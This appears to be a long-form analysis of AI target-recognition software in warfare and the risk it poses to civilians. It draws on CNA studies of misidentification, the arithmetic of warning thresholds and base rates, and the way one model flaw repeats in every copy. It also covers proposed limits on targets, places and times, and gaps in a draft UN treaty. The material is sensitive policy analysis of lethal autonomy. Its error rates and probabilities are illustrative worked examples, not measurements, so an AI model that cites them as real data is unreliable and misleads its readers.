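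Drawing on about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into misperception, in which civilians look or behave like a threat, and misassociation, in which someone attaches correct information about an enemy to the wrong person or vehicle. The girls with sickles are a case of misperception. Precise bombs don't protect civilians whom the crew has mistaken for a target. Before 2009, commanders in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians mostly died because they were near a genuine target, and their efforts to reduce the deaths failed.

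CNA's figure is the share of casualties that began with a misidentification. It is often a useful reminder that human judgement is fallible, but it doesn't measure how often soldiers who looked at a harmless person saw a threat. Calculating that rate would require the number of looks, which nobody has published. A machine that errs in 2% of cases would be worse than soldiers who made 100 such mistakes in 10,000 looks, but much better than soldiers who made 100 in 1,000.

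### What machines could prevent

Lewis and Ilachinski propose using recognition software to stop attacks. A program could monitor the edges of the picture and warn a crew when someone enters the target area. It could compare the latest images with those used to estimate civilian harm, and flag an extra car beside a building. It could also detect that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew had been following, or identify a red cross that they missed. Australian forces have already field-tested software that recognizes protective symbols. Lewis and Ilachinski find that several of these tools might have helped avert the Kabul strike.

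For tools that warn of civilians, a false negative becomes the more harmful error because it leaves a civilian unnoticed, while a false positive only causes a needless pause. If missing a civilian is ten times worse than pausing needlessly, the software should issue a warning whenever the probability that a civilian is present exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. A model far too unreliable to select a target could therefore still be good enough to interrupt a strike.

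Crews will start to ignore these warnings if they come too often. If the warnings are usually right, crews may treat no warning as proof that no civilians are present, which is automation bias again. But at 500 metres, a camera that can't show a shovel's blade may also fail to show a child behind a wall.

Some reductions in civilian harm need no software. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan recorded each incident of civilian harm, looked for patterns and changed their procedures. Civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski, and CNA found no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. That work depended on people who tracked incidents. Military Times reports that in early 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%, and reduced Central Command's team for assessing civilian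 casualties from ten people to one.

The larger claim is that machines could identify targets themselves and make fewer mistakes than soldiers. They don't tire, panic or want revenge, and an uncrewed weapon can wait without putting a crew at risk. Albergotti compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. CNA used the same comparison in 2018 to argue the opposite, citing a study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary ones, although they were never at fault. The cars have changed since then, but CNA's underlying point still holds, because a weapon can follow its rules and still kill more civilians than a soldier would have. Developers of self-driving cars can also count miles and crashes, while no comparable public record exists for weapons.

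### One flaw in every copy

A model can make fewer errors than soldiers on average but concentrate them on one group of people. Suppose soldiers mistake any farm tool for a rifle 2% of the time, while a model mistakes only one local type of hoe for a rifle, but does so every time. If that hoe makes up 1% of all tools, the model's average error rate is 1%, half that of the soldiers. But in the one valley where every farmer uses the hoe, the model labels all of them as armed.

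If one soldier mistakes a hoe for a weapon, a second soldier may catch the error, but a second drone running the same model repeats it. Engineers can fix every copy of the model at once by adding pictures of hoes to the training data, but only after someone has discovered the problem.

The number of strikes matters as well. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong person but lets an army carry out three times as many, 50% more people die by mistake. Albergotti, who thinks machines may prove safer overall, warns that automation could in the worst case "make deadly errors at scale". A fair comparison between soldiers and machines therefore has to count deaths over a whole campaign as well as errors per decision.

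### Limits on targets, places and times

CNA argues that a human decision to fire, the safeguard governments mention most often, isn't enough, because humans fired at the girls with sickles. It recommends controls over the whole process of choosing targets and suggests introducing lethal autonomy first where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water or in air defence.

The strongest limit is on the type of target. If a weapon may attack only tanks, radars and missile launchers, it doesn't need to identify what a person is holding. These targets are also large enough for a camera to resolve at distances where a shovel is a blur. A farmer on foot would no longer be a permitted target, though the weapon could still mistake an armoured tractor for a tank or hit a tank whose crew is surrendering.

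Limiting where a detector is used can make its alarms more reliable by raising the base rate, the share of people there who are armed fighters. The detector that had a precision of 19% in the town would reach 99.8% on a stretch of front where nine in ten people are armed fighters. But an old man who refused to leave his farm there still faces the same 2% chance of a false alarm, and an operator who has learned that the alarms are nearly always right is less likely to question his.

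A weapon encounters more people when it searches for longer or over a wider area. Suppose it wrongly identifies one harmless person in 1,000 as a target, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false identification is about 5% if it searches a small area for ten minutes and passes over 50 people, but 63% if it searches a wide area for hours and passes over 1,000. A short flight also leaves less time for a bus to arrive or for a fighter to put down his weapon.

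These limits suit some wars better than others. Armed forces want recognition software partly for fighting infantry in towns, where the targets are people, many civilians are present and a search may last for hours. Strict limits would rule out that use, at least until someone can measure the software's errors in those conditions.

International rules may also fail to cover much of the problem. In November 2026, states at a UN conference were deciding whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny, relaying The Intercept, reports that the treaty would not cover systems such as Maven, because the UN definition covers only single systems that both select and strike a target. At Barisha, the software found the vehicle and a person ordered the attack, so a treaty with that definition would not have applied.
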